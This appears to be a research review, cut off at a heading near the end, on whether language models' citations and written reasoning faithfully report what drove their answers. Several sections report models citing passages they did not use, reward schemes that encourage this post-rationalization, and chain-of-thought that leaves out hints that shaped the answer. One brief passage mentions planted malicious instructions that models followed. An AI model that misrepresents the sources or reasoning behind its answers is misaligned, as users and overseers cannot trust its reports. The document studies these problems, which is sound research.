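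Even when the new citation is plainly wrong, the answer need not have come from memory. The model might have known that Ledger played the Joker, written the answer, and then matched its words to a passage. Or it might have read the name in passage 1, written it, and then chosen the citation by matching words. In the second case passage 1 did influence the answer, and the original citation was faithful, though the model had an unreliable way of choosing it. The planting test gives the same result both times. (*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines how a model chooses citations internally.)

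So Khan and Bhuyan go too far when they describe about one citation in seven as unfaithful. Their 14% is the share of citations that four planted words could move. The share of ordinary citations that misstate an answer's source could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model that answers from memory may cite passage 1 both before and after the words are planted.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where answers come from. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false number depended on the passages, while one that repeats the original must have taken it from memory. In one run, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three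 of those passages.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model of the three agents, 35 of 426 answers (8.2%) came from memory by this test. All 35 carried a citation. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model tested (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%.

The 7B model usually did depend on its passages for these questions. Of 220 answers that it could also produce without passages, 191 followed the false number. This makes it plausible that many of the citations in the planting test moved after the model had read the right passage, although the two experiments used different questions and prompts.

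The editing test is also hard to interpret because its results depend on how the passages are edited. Abbas and colleagues first altered the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. Moving a year by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by more than a century gave 16.3%. With the larger changes, a model may have read the passage and rejected the date as absurd.

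They also report that automatic support checks could not tell answers from memory apart from the rest. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it has written from memory. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit this experiment, because the false number had replaced the true one everywhere. None of the passages cited for the 35 answers from memory contained the number in the answer, while 96.5% of the cited answers that did depend on the passages cited one containing their number. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the failure looks like a weakness of the checking models. When the passages are unaltered and agree with the model's memory, comparing the texts can't show whether an answer came from memory.

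### Rewarding better citations

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the training reward. After each attempt, software would plant a few of the answer's words in an uncited passage, run the model again, and reduce the reward if the citation moved to that passage. This requires an extra run but no judge model. They have not trained a model this way.

The penalty alone would be easy to satisfy. A model that always cited passage 1 would never be penalized, because the words always go into a passage it did not cite. Preventing this requires a separate reward for citing passages that support the answer. The model could also learn to ignore the ends of passages if the words always go there. Varying their position would help with that.

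Several teams already reward models for citing sources that support their answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a judge model scores whether the cited documents contain every fact needed for the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant citations so that the agent can't cite everything. A competent judge should reject the Batman episode as a source on Heath Ledger, but it would accept passage 1 whether or not the model had used it.

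Rewarding a model for citing supporting text can even encourage post-rationalization. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research answers, and as part of the reward, a judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how fully the cited text supports it. If the model writes a true claim from memory and the judge thinks it needs a citation, the claim scores 0 without one and 1 if the model finds a passage that fully supports it. The citation usefully gives the reader something to check, but the training has rewarded the model for attaching a source it did not use.

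### Letting a model cite its own memory

As a different remedy, Wallat and colleagues suggest letting the model cite "model memory" as a source. Larger models sometimes do something similar without being asked. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases with the 14B Qwen model, the answer included the altered number, the number from the model's memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong; the 7B model produced such an answer once.

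*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a task called Context-Prior Augmented Citation Generation. "Context" means the supplied documents, and "prior" means knowledge from the model's training. Every citation must lead either to an extract from a document or to a short passage that the model writes from that knowledge, with a confidence score.

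In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document says the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't name the capital. The model cites the document for the signing. For the capital, it cites its own statement, with a confidence of 0.8, that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam.

To teach a model to do this, Shen and colleagues first sample several passages from its memory for each question. The confidence score in the training data is the share of those passages that contain the right answer, so four out of five gives 0.8. GPT-4o then helps write example responses that combine both kinds of source, and software rejects those with wrong answers or unsupported citations. Training gives extra weight to the references, confidence scores and citation markers, which would otherwise count for little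 because they are short.

The table compares Llama-3.1-70B prompted with two examples to the same model after this training. "Supported" means an automatic check found that the cited text implies the statement.

| Where the answer was available | Accuracy | Document citations supported | Memory citations supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | 73.1% → 85.7% | 62.0% → 68.5% | 66.7% → 88.1% |
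| Documents only | 63.4% → 71.3% | 40.4% → 54.4% | 50.0% → 82.1% |
| Memory only | 57.3% → 75.6% | 46.2% → 62.0% | 81.9% → 89.8% |

The 18-point gain when only memory had the answer is a strong practical argument for the approach, because a model restricted to its documents would have to decline those questions or cite something that doesn't contain the answer. The confidence scores are also reasonably informative, differing on average from the actual share of correct memory passages by about 0.1.

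The high support for memory citations is hardly surprising, because the model wrote both the statement and the passage behind it. The passage could still be false, or it could have come from somewhere other than memory. Shen and colleagues take such figures as a sign that models cite more faithfully when they use internal knowledge, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

Shen and colleagues found signs of the latter, which they call plagiarism. On questions that the model had seemed unable to answer from memory, some of its "memory" passages contained the answer, presumably because it had rewritten a document. After training, 5.4% of the 8B model's memory passages on these questions contained the answer, as did 10.5% of the 70B model's, down from 14.3% and 11.1% with prompting. They chose not to penalize this, because a good rewrite may be more useful to the reader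 than a poor document. But it is the reverse of post-rationalization and equally misleading to someone who wants to know where an answer came from.

A memory citation also gives the reader nothing outside the model to check. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) addresses this by training a model to link facts to the titles of its training documents, so that it can cite a title without searching. A citation is again judged by whether the named document supports the statement, even though the model may have learned the same fact from many other documents.

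None of Shen and colleagues' five measures tests whether the labels are true, but Abbas and colleagues' method could be used to test this. If the labels are true, changing a fact in the documents and rerunning the model should change the statements that cite a document for that fact, but not those that cite memory.

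## Deleting documents to see which ones mattered

Abbas and colleagues changed a number in the passages to see whether the answer changed with it. That test works only when the answer contains a fact that is easy to swap. Another test, which works for any answer, is to delete a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

For a model that reads some documents and answers once, the main weakness of this test is duplicated information. In a search agent, deleting a document can also change what the agent searches for next, so the experimenter has to rerun the rest of the search. A 2026 experiment that did this found that about a third of the documents an agent read mattered to the search but looked useless on their own. Such documents very likely exist, but the one-third figure is doubtful because nobody measured how much the reruns would have differed without any deletion.

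### ContextCite

The simplest deletion test, leave-one-out, deletes each source in turn and records how far the probability of the original response falls. It takes one run per source, so a text of 98 sentences takes 98 runs. ContextCite, the 2024 method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scored a text of that length with 32 runs:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal chances, and compute the probability p of the original response given what remains. Do this 32 times.
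2. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The weight on each sentence is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. It needs few runs because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the 98-sentence example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response.

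Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew what had caused the model's response. They planted malicious instructions in a text and kept the cases where the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose we ask a model when a ferry service opened and give it three passages. Passages A and B both date the opening to 1962, and passage C lists ticket prices. The model gives "1962" a probability of 0.9 if its input includes A, B or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither.

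| Passage | Fall in probability when deleted alone | Weight in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.2 |
| B | 0 | 2.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B the same score as the price list, although deleting both would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The linear model (fitted here to all eight combinations, without LASSO) does better because some of those combinations leave out both copies, but it divides the weight between A and B. If B did not exist, A would have a weight of 4.4, even though the language model would depend on the date just as much.

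Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. They would also give A and B equal shares, as *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves for duplicated attempts at a reasoning problem. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the sources of a search answer. However, it starts from a language model's judgement of how well each source supports each point, so its scores measure support rather than influence.

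Duplicates are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in long PDFs used to test question answering. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the location marked as the evidence. In a larger sample from the same benchmark, the share for financial reports was 14 of 26. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The marked evidence is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in that page's text and twice on page 34.

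Yuan and colleagues then covered up the evidence in questions that four models had answered correctly, with a copy always among the pages supplied.

| What they covered | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| The marked location | 76–94% |
| Every known copy | 20–53% |

For 41–56% of these answers, covering the marked location made no difference, but covering every copy made the answer wrong. Random covers of the same size changed only 4–10% of answers. The samples are small (25 to 32 answers per model), but the effect is large in all four models. ContextCite had the same problem as in the ferry example, scoring marked blocks of text with a copy elsewhere about a third as high as those without one.

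Masking every copy is the obvious remedy, but the copies must first be found. Yuan and colleagues' automatic detector found just over half of the pages with copies. For the three models they compared, masking what it found had 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy. Even with a perfect detector, masking would show only that the answer depended on the fact, not whether the model read "1962" in passage A or passage B.

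Parametric memory can act as another copy, and an experimenter can't delete it by editing the context. If the ferry's opening date was already in the model's memory, deleting A and B together might change nothing, even if the model had taken the date from A. This probably helps explain why deletion did poorly in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, which tested whether deletion scores could separate answers that followed an altered number from answers that followed memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the 7B Qwen model. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues concluded that even this measured what the model had in memory rather than what it had used.

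### Cheaper scores

Most work since 2024 has tried to reduce the computation that deletion requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out partly by running the deletions on a smaller model. The smaller that model is, the less closely its scores match the original model's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that runs the deletions once, on a training set, to learn which of the model's attention heads to rely on. Attention heads are components that weight earlier words when the model produces the next one. Scoring a new answer then takes only the attention weights from the run that produced it. AT2 was about as accurate as running many deletions for every answer, and used several times less compute.

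The newest version is for models that pick from a fixed list of options without writing any text. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate leave-one-out scores from attention weights. The predictor adds 2–7% to the time a decision takes. Leave-one-out was 33–36 times slower, and ContextCite with 128 deletions was 68–88 times slower.

On 3,279 questions, Jevidence also identified the evidence marked by human annotators more accurately than leave-one-out did, although it had learned only from leave-one-out scores. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues state that they want to find relevant evidence, not what influenced the model, and their benchmark tests for relevant evidence. Leave-one-out did worse where the evidence was duplicated or where the model could answer without the context. In the second case, a score near zero for every passage may correctly measure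 influence, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. The results therefore show that Jevidence is a good way to find passages worth reading, but not that it identifies causes better than deletion does.

### Replaying a search without one document

All of these methods keep the other documents fixed. In a search, an early document can supply a name for a later query, so deleting that document should change what the later query retrieves. *LOTAPO* (2026), a training method, replaces one search and its results with a deletion marker and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes, but it doesn't rerun the later searches. If the deleted search supplied a name for a later one, the later search's results stay in the context, so the deleted search gets too little credit.

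In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) reran a search agent with individual paragraphs deleted. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can search Wikipedia up to four times and reads up to ten paragraphs after each search. They first ran it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, all chosen so that the search engine could find the supporting articles. Then they deleted one paragraph the agent had read, kept everything before that point as recorded, and let the agent continue with the remaining paragraphs. They repeated this for every paragraph at every step.

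One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming, belonged to. The first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010. It doesn't mention her party, so a model given only this passage and the question can't answer from it. But the agent put her name into its next query, which returned a passage with her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the first passage bridge evidence because it is useful for the search it makes possible.

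They measure three changes for each deletion, each arranged so that a positive number means the document had helped:

- **Answer (a):** the F1 score of the original answer minus that of the new one.
- **Next query (q):** how well the original next query retrieved the supporting documents, minus the same figure for the new query. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when those documents rank near the top.
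- **Turns (e):** the number of turns in the new run minus the number in the original.

The three are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added:

causal score = (a + 1)/2 + (q + 1)/2 + (e + 2)/5

A deletion that changes nothing scores 1.4 (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4), and a document counts as having mattered if deleting it scores higher than that.

The comparison is with a static score, which leaves the search out. A reader model answers the question once with only that document and once with no document, and the static score is the gain in F1. Here are the results for all 23,322 observations, each of which is one document at one step:

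| | Deletion hurt the search | Deletion did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Document helped the reader on its own | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Document did not help on its own | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Of the documents that helped the reader, 34% hurt the search when deleted, compared with 37% of those that didn't help.

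### A static score that is nearly always zero

Only 3.3% of the documents improved the reader's answer. This is unsurprising, because answering a HotpotQA question usually requires facts from two articles, and 7.5% of the documents contained the answer. The reader's average F1 was 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one. A low static score therefore often means that the reader failed both with and without the document.

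As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, this almost completely determines the headline figure. Deleting a document hurt the search in 36.85% of cases, and 96.7% of documents had a low static score. If the two were independent, we would expect 0.967 × 0.3685 = 35.6% of documents to fall in the bridge group, and the observed figure was 35.7%. The 35.7% therefore adds very little information beyond the correlation.

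They repeated the comparison with a static measure that varies more. It combines a keyword-matching score with a model's relevance rating, and it uses only the 9,600 documents on which the two agreed. About 27% of these rated high. The bridge group was 27.2% of the total, and the correlation was −0.016. Deleting a document hurt the search 37% of the time, whether the document was rated high or low.

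This deals with the objection that the reader was too weak. But it makes the causal score look stranger, because a document's relevance to the question made no difference to whether deleting it hurt. The documents an agent needs may really be unrelated to the ones that look relevant, or much of the causal score may be noise, which would also be unrelated to relevance.

### Extra turns and wrong answers

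The causal score adds answers and turns together, so "mattered" can mean several things. These are the scores for some invented cases in which the next query is equally good in both runs:

| Effect of deleting the document | Causal score | Counts as having mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.4 | No |
| Same answer, one more turn | 1.6 | Yes |
| A right answer becomes wrong, same number of turns | 1.9 | Yes |
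| A wrong answer becomes right, three more turns | 1.5 | Yes |

In the last case, the agent got the question right only without the document, yet the score treats the document as helpful.

On average, deleting a document added 0.13 turns, the only measure that got worse. The answer's F1 rose by 0.02 and the next query's score by 0.05. The mean causal score was 1.391, just below the point of no effect, so documents did slightly more harm than good on average. Many individual documents could still have been essential, but these averages give no reason to think that most of the 8,331 bridge documents were needed for a right answer.

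Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report how many documents passed the 1.4 cut-off on turns alone. Elsewhere in the paper, they count the named entities (people, places and other things with names) in each group of documents using a cut-off of 1.6, which excludes a document whose only effect was one extra turn. With that cut-off, bridge documents contain 17% of the entities. Counts of entities and documents aren't directly comparable, but the bridge group may well be much smaller under the stricter cut-off.

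### Would the search have changed anyway?

Deleting a document to see whether it mattered assumes that a rerun with nothing deleted would repeat the original search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token, and used the same hardware throughout. They acknowledge that the model still isn't perfectly repeatable, and they report no rerun with all the documents left in.

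Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a case where 1,000 completions at temperature 0 with a fixed seed included 80 different texts. Agents can magnify such differences, because changing one word in a query can bring back different documents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' success rates varied between runs at temperature 0 about as much as at higher temperatures, and sometimes more.

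*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model running locally, one request at a time with a fixed seed, produced the same output every time. Much of the variation between runs comes from servers that process changing numbers of requests together. The Bridge Evidence agent may have been just as repeatable, depending on how its requests were run.

Reruns need to be checked against the original run, because they can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when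 a tool would fail. This fault needn't affect a search of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but it went unnoticed until someone compared the copies with the original. None of the earlier replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reported a measured rate of agreement.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect the noise to average out over tens of thousands of observations. This is reasonable for the mean of each change, but it doesn't work for a count of documents above a threshold. Random variation puts some documents above 1.4 and others below it, and every document above it counts as having mattered.

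Bridge Evidence lacks a placebo control. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of ways to diagnose agents' failures, includes one that puts the agent's own original action back and continues the run from there. For Bridge Evidence, the placebo would be to give the agent all of the same paragraphs again, continue the run, and compute the causal score. The share of these reruns scoring above 1.4 would show how much of the 36.85% to expect from chance. Mahale similarly proposes that nobody should report an effect smaller than the differences between unaltered replays.

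Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, deleting any paragraph would shorten the input and move the paragraphs after it, which can be enough to change an agent's next query. The paragraph then affected that run, but not because the agent used its content. Deleting plainly irrelevant paragraphs would measure this effect, much as Yuan and colleagues' random covers did. If those deletions also hurt the search 30% of the time, most of the reported effect would be ordinary instability.

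Duplicates can have the opposite effect, making a useful document look unnecessary. The Hawaii question may be an example. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the agent's first search also returned the fact that Lingle was the first Republican governor of Hawaii since 1962. If that fact came from a separate passage, the agent could still have learned her name, and even her party, without the passage that calls her the sixth governor. The paper doesn't give the causal score for this example. The true share of bridge documents could therefore be lower than 35.7% because of noise or higher because of duplicates, and the experiment doesn't show which.

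### Names that reach the next query

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested their explanation that bridge documents work by supplying names. They call an entity discriminative if it is more common in a question's supporting documents than in the other search results. Among 227,139 observations, discriminative entities appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in other documents, a ratio of 4.02 before rounding. When matching any one word of a name counted as an appearance, the rates were 14.4% and 8.2%.

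The result doesn't depend on replays, so the noise problem doesn't affect it. But it is a correlation, and the question could produce part of it. For example, "Hawaii" is in the question about the governor, so it probably appears in both the supporting documents and the agent's queries. The method as described doesn't exclude names that the agent already had. Counting only names that were new to the agent would be a better test.

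The link to bridge documents is weaker still. Discriminative entities from bridge documents appeared in the next query 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those from documents that both scores rated useful. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive. The Lingle example illustrates how a document can steer a search, but these figures don't establish that most bridge documents work that way.

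### What a list of final citations leaves out

Even one clear case matters for citations. The Bridge Evidence agent is told to cite document numbers with its answer. On the Hawaii question, it could answer "Republican" and cite only the passage that gives Lingle's party, leaving out the passage that led it to Lingle. That citation could still be both correct and faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

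The omission does the most harm when the early document is wrong. Suppose the first passage had named the wrong person as the sixth governor. The agent would have looked up that person's party, found a reliable passage, and cited it. A reader who checked the citation would find accurate information about the wrong person. The mistake would be visible only in the search log, where the second query contains the wrong name.

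Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not compare the agent's citations with the documents whose deletion mattered. The nearest evidence comes from conversations in which an assistant uses tools. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim came from the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record the assistant had looked up. Attribution from the final message alone gave its highest score to a cancellation confirmation that doesn't mention insurance.

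The method applies attribution repeatedly. It finds the earlier messages that a statement depends on, then does the same for each of those messages until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. This raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models. Language models wrote the reference chains and people checked a sample, so the scores measure agreement with those chains, not the effect of deleting a source. Tracing back also takes more computation, since the method follows up to three earlier messages at each of up to eight levels and needs another run of the model for nearly every message it explains.

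## When saved reasoning contradicts new evidence

A model's saved reasoning can still contain an error after the source document is corrected. Suppose a model reads that a governor was a Democrat and notes this in its reasoning. If software then replaces the passage with one identifying the governor as a Republican, the model's context contains both claims. Its answer can follow either the new passage or the old reasoning.

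*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) found that the outcome depends heavily on how the software requests the answer. The usual test of whether reasoning matters, deleting it and checking whether the answers get worse, did not reveal this dependence.

### Earlier tests of written reasoning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the suggestion.

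In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what percentage of the whole population has at least four, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the altered figure and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model picked 4.67%.

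The reasoning clearly affected that answer, but how often it did so varied a lot between tasks. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

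Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in later models. They altered one step of reasoning that had led to a right answer, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The second figure may be too high. Human annotators checked one group of these hard-task cases that an automatic rule had counted as following the error, and judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of them. But the effect of difficulty is hard to dismiss, because changing a number in harder arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

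For reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, much of the recent evidence comes from hint tests like Turpin and colleagues'. The experimenter adds a hint, keeps the cases where it changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. The rates also depend on how mentions are counted, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

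Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be a fair, if incomplete, account. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests, replacing it with three dots or training the model to forget individual steps. Reasoning passed if the answer changed, and in some models more than half of it did. When they sampled each question 16 times, a small Gemma model mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once almost 90% of the time. Repeated sampling hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the options. The objection is good, but someone inspecting a trace normally has only one attempt to read. The automatic measures can also disagree. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares several on two models whose order could be predicted from their hint tests,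 and reports that one measure reversed the order.

Reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, the rate of such contradictions ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also mentioned hints only 25% of the time, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases where the reasoning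 contains nothing false, but a reader couldn't have predicted the model's action from it.

Even when part of the reasoning matters, it's hard to tell which part by reading it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step by restarting the model 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after. In one geometry problem, a remark that the problem setup might contain an error had no effect, but a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Both remarks would probably pass a check for step consistency. Language-model judges that read the text beat a simple baseline at finding the steps that mattered, but did much worse than the best performance the measurements allowed.

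### Crossing two versions of the evidence

All these tests measure whether something in the prompt or the reasoning affected the answer. Li and colleagues examined whether the answer follows the reasoning or the evidence when the two disagree.

They started with questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each one, they made a second version of the supporting paragraphs by replacing the answer with another of the same type. In one case, for example, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. They kept a pair of versions only if a checking model could get the intended answer from each. The model under test then reasoned from each version, and the software saved both pieces of reasoning. Crossing the paragraphs with the reasoning gives four combinations:

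| Paragraphs at answer time | Source of the saved reasoning | If the model gives the original answer | If it gives the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Right | Wrong |
| Edited | Edited | Wrong | Right |
| Original | Edited | Follows the paragraphs | Follows the reasoning |
| Edited | Original | Follows the reasoning | Follows the paragraphs |

The model answered each combination in two ways, neither of which was meant to let it reason any further:

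- **Continuation.** The software gives the model the question and the current paragraphs, puts the saved reasoning in the block where the model normally thinks, closes the block, and has the model write its answer.
- **Separate answer call.** The software sends a new request with thinking switched off. The message contains the question, the saved reasoning and the current paragraphs, in that order.

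### Using the reasoning and deferring to it

The table shows how often the answer followed the current paragraphs when they conflicted with the saved reasoning, and how much accuracy fell when Li and colleagues deleted reasoning that agreed with the paragraphs.

| Model and question set | Follows current evidence: continuation | Separate call | Points lost without reasoning: continuation | Separate call |
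|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

Answers followed the new evidence 29.9 to 60.6 points more often with the separate call. When the models continued from the saved reasoning, most answers repeated its outdated conclusion. When the saved reasoning and the paragraphs agreed, the separate call was at most 1.9 points less accurate for gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight OpenAI model) and Gemma4-E4B, and more accurate for Qwen3-14B.

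The deletion results do not show this gap. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points and changed about a fifth of the answers in both configurations. Gemma4-E4B lost more accuracy after the deletion in the configuration where it followed the reasoning less.

Deleting the reasoning doesn't show which source the model's answer came from, because the reasoning and the paragraphs normally contain the same answer, like the two ferry passages. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b got 96.7% right with its reasoning and 92.0% right without it. It could have copied every answer from its reasoning and still lost little accuracy when the reasoning was deleted. An experimenter has to make the two sources disagree to see which one the answer follows.

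These percentages cover only the pairs in which each piece of reasoning stated its own version's answer and not the other's, which left Li and colleagues with 533 of 683 HotpotQA pairs for gpt-oss-20b. Reasoning with a vaguer conclusion might be easier to override. Selection can affect the results of tests like these. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) found that counting only the questions GLM-5.3 had answered correctly raised its measured faithfulness by 7.4 points. But selection can't explain the gap between the two configurations, because both received the same pairs and the same reasoning.

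### How much of the gap comes from input order

The reasoning comes last under continuation, while the paragraphs come last in the separate call. To test whether this order matters, Li and colleagues repeated the separate call with the reasoning last and everything else unchanged. The table shows how far evidence-following fell and what share of the gap between the configurations that drop accounts for.

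| Model | HotpotQA: fall in points | Share of gap | MuSiQue: fall in points | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.2 | 13% | 20.3 | 40% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 36.4 | 60% | 36.6 | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.3 | 68% | 27.2 | 91% |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, much of the apparent reliance on earlier reasoning is a tendency to follow whatever comes last. For gpt-oss-20b, most of the gap comes from putting the reasoning in the thinking block and from the different instructions, but these changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Evidence-following rose by 3.2 to 7.7 points when the text was labelled as the model's own earlier reasoning, so the label did not make the model rely on the text more.

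Because the order of documents and reasoning matters, the 24.0% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary search episodes. In a loop like Search-R1's, new documents arrive after the old reasoning, and the model can write another thought before it answers. The continuation test puts the new documents first and leaves out the extra thought. It is closer to a system that saves its reasoning and later replaces the documents that reasoning was based on.

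Outdated conclusions do persist in more ordinary settings, though. In an example from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), an agent diagnosing a cloud failure concludes that the data store Redis has been discarding entries. A later tool result shows Redis working normally, but the agent's final answer still blames it. In *STALE* (2026), a memory system for agents retrieved the updated evidence in 67.8–77.5% of cases, depending on the type of question, yet the answers did not reliably reflect it. When new evidence arrived and the system recalled the matching old entry, it marked that entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time. Neither result shows that saved reasoning was the cause.

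### The last line of the reasoning

Li and colleagues also split the reasoning of two Qwen3 models to find out which part helps. These are exact-match scores under continuation, with all the evidence in view:

| Reasoning supplied | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Last line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
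| Everything except the last line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |

The last line alone, which normally contains the conclusion, is nearly as useful as the whole text. Without it, the other lines add almost nothing for the 4B model on HotpotQA, but they keep about two thirds of the benefit for the 14B model, presumably because they already contain the answer or the facts behind it.

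A wrong conclusion in the reasoning causes far more errors than a missing step. Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph and left the evidence unchanged. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made 39.9–63.6% of previously right answers wrong, and in 27.5–41.8% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the step most similar to a supporting sentence made 5.4–16.3% of the answers wrong.

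### Corrections that are harder to make

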